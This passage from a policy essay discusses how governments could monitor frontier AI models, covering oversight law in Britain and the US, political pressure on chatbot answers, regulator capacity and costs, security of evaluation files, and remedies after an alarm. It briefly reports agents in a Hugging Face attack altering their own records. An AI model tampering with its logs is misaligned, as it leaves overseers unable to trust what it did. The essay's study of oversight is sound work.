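Britain has no comparable law. In July 2024 the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Parliament has not passed such an act, and AISI still depends on developers' consent. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can make an online service demonstrate in real time how its algorithms work. But as passed, the Act covered chatbots mainly when they searched the web or let users share content, and it dealt with illegal material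 and harm to children. It gave Ofcom no general authority to check whether a model can escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

### Political pressure on what models say

A government that regularly questions chatbots about pathogens can just as easily question them about politics. China already does something like this. A 2024 Chinese standard calls for developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions, including some that check for violations of "core socialist values", and a separate set of questions that the model should refuse to answer. This method resembles the probing that safety researchers recommend.

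American officials have also objected to chatbots' opinions. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Bailey did this without a monitoring agency. An agency that could delay a company's next model could apply much more pressure, perhaps without putting anything in writing.

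The First Amendment gives some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their power over regulated companies to punish or suppress speech they dislike. The case concerned a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the gun-rights group. But a company has to sue its regulator to use this protection, and a developer waiting for a licence might change the model's answer instead.

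Congress could reduce the temptation by limiting what the agency may test. The July FRONTIER Act concentrates on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from specified causes. That definition doesn't include harm to a president's reputation. But with a limit this narrow, the regulator would also ignore chatbots that encourage users' delusions or give bad medical advice. Congress could add more harms, but it would have to name them in the law, and a court should be able to strike out test questions that go beyond the list.

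Independent agencies have been harder to create in the United States since June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended the legal protections that had made it difficult for presidents to dismiss agency officials. The July bill didn't propose an independent office anyway, because the commerce secretary would appoint its head. The White House's influence over the American centre's reporting shows why independence matters. The president would have less direct control over private verifiers, though the new office would grant and revoke their licences.

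### Weak agencies, stolen secrets and false comfort

A regulator without enough staff would either delay releases or approve models it hadn't properly examined. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to pass a government test is binding only to the extent that the agency can carry out the test. If five developers each released a new version every two months, the regulator would have 30 reviews to do a year. The American centre has averaged about 24 evaluations a year, and many of them were probably less demanding than a licensing decision would be.

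More funding could solve much of this. If the government placed 20 evaluators in each of five companies, at $400,000 a year per evaluator including equipment and support, the programme would cost $40 million a year. That is four times the centre's annual budget, but each of these companies spends billions on AI. Developers could pay through fees, as drug companies do for reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration. Congress would have to set the fees by law so that a developer couldn't withhold payment after a bad result.

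The objection that regulation slows releases applies more to licensing than to monitoring. A company can sell a model while officials probe it and auditors read its records. Good monitoring might even let a regulator approve models faster, since the regulator could correct mistakes later. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies, so oversight of those models has to rely more on testing before release.

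A monitoring agency would also collect secrets that attackers want. Even without any users' conversations, its files could contain methods for defeating the safeguards of every leading model. In 2017 attackers used a hacking method stolen from the US National Security Agency to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted hospitals across England. An agency can limit the damage by telling developers about flaws quickly, deleting its instructions for exploiting them once they are fixed, and working on developers' premises. Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers could require the auditors who check their compliance each year to read records on site, and could restrict what those auditors copy.

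Monitoring can also make people feel safer than they are. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless verification is independent and records are made as events happen. An auditor who arrives six months later may find only the company's reconstruction of events. Automatic logs would help, but agents in the Hugging Face attack altered some of their own records, so developers should keep logs where their models can't change them. Officials should also state what they didn't examine. A clean result from public probes doesn't cover the models a company uses internally, but a headline saying that a developer "passed" would probably leave that out.

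The last objection is that much of today's oversight would stop if the people involved changed their minds. Voluntary access has given AISI detailed knowledge of companies' safeguards, and companies might become somewhat more guarded if every meeting could lead to a fine. But they can withdraw from a voluntary agreement just when an investigation becomes uncomfortable. Governments can also lose interest. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies. The board existed under an executive order, so ending its work required no vote in Congress. A statute would protect an AI monitor better, though Congress could still cut its budget.

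### What should happen after an alarm

Suppose nightly probes show that a model has begun to answer questions it refused last week about making a pathogen. Once the authority has confirmed the result, it should be able to order the developer to preserve its logs and hand over its version records within days, so that it can find out what changed. If a filter has failed, the developer may be able to restore it the same afternoon. The authority can then repeat the test with new questions, in case the developer has blocked only the ones it was shown.

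It may help to separate the people who investigate from those who punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline or ground its planes, and courts can't admit its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Engineers can therefore speak to it more freely. An AI institute could play a similar role while a regulator issued orders, provided the regulator had to respond publicly to the institute's recommendations by a deadline.

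When a repair takes time, the regulator needs options short of a shutdown. It could require the developer to block a subject, switch off an agent's access to the internet or restrict a feature to verified customers. Suspending a whole model takes it away from everyone who uses it safely, including businesses that have built products on it.

The July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict or stop a model's use, even inside the company, but only after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer would get a quick hearing at which the government had to prove its case. Verification organisations would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk, but the secretary would have no duty to act on the referral. Most problems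 found through monitoring would be too minor to meet that standard, and for those the July text mainly provides penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules.

The US government had no procedure designed for blocking AI models when it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Its own centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Acting quickly can be justified when a model makes serious cyberattacks much easier, and the administration already had the power to impose export controls. But Congress designed these controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. They don't require officials to show that a model is unsafe, try a narrower remedy first or tell the developer what it must fix. The main export-control statute, from 2018, also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government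 agencies, so a company has few ways to appeal. Later Fable models are on sale, but the episode set no standard that other developers could follow to avoid being blocked.

Italy handled an equally sudden order better in 2023. On 30 March its data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Less than two weeks later the authority publicly told OpenAI what to change, such as giving users clearer information and a way to object to the use of their data. OpenAI made enough of these changes for ChatGPT to return on 28 April. The authority had acted before hearing OpenAI's side, which is hard to avoid in an emergency, but the company soon knew what it had to do and could have challenged the order in court.
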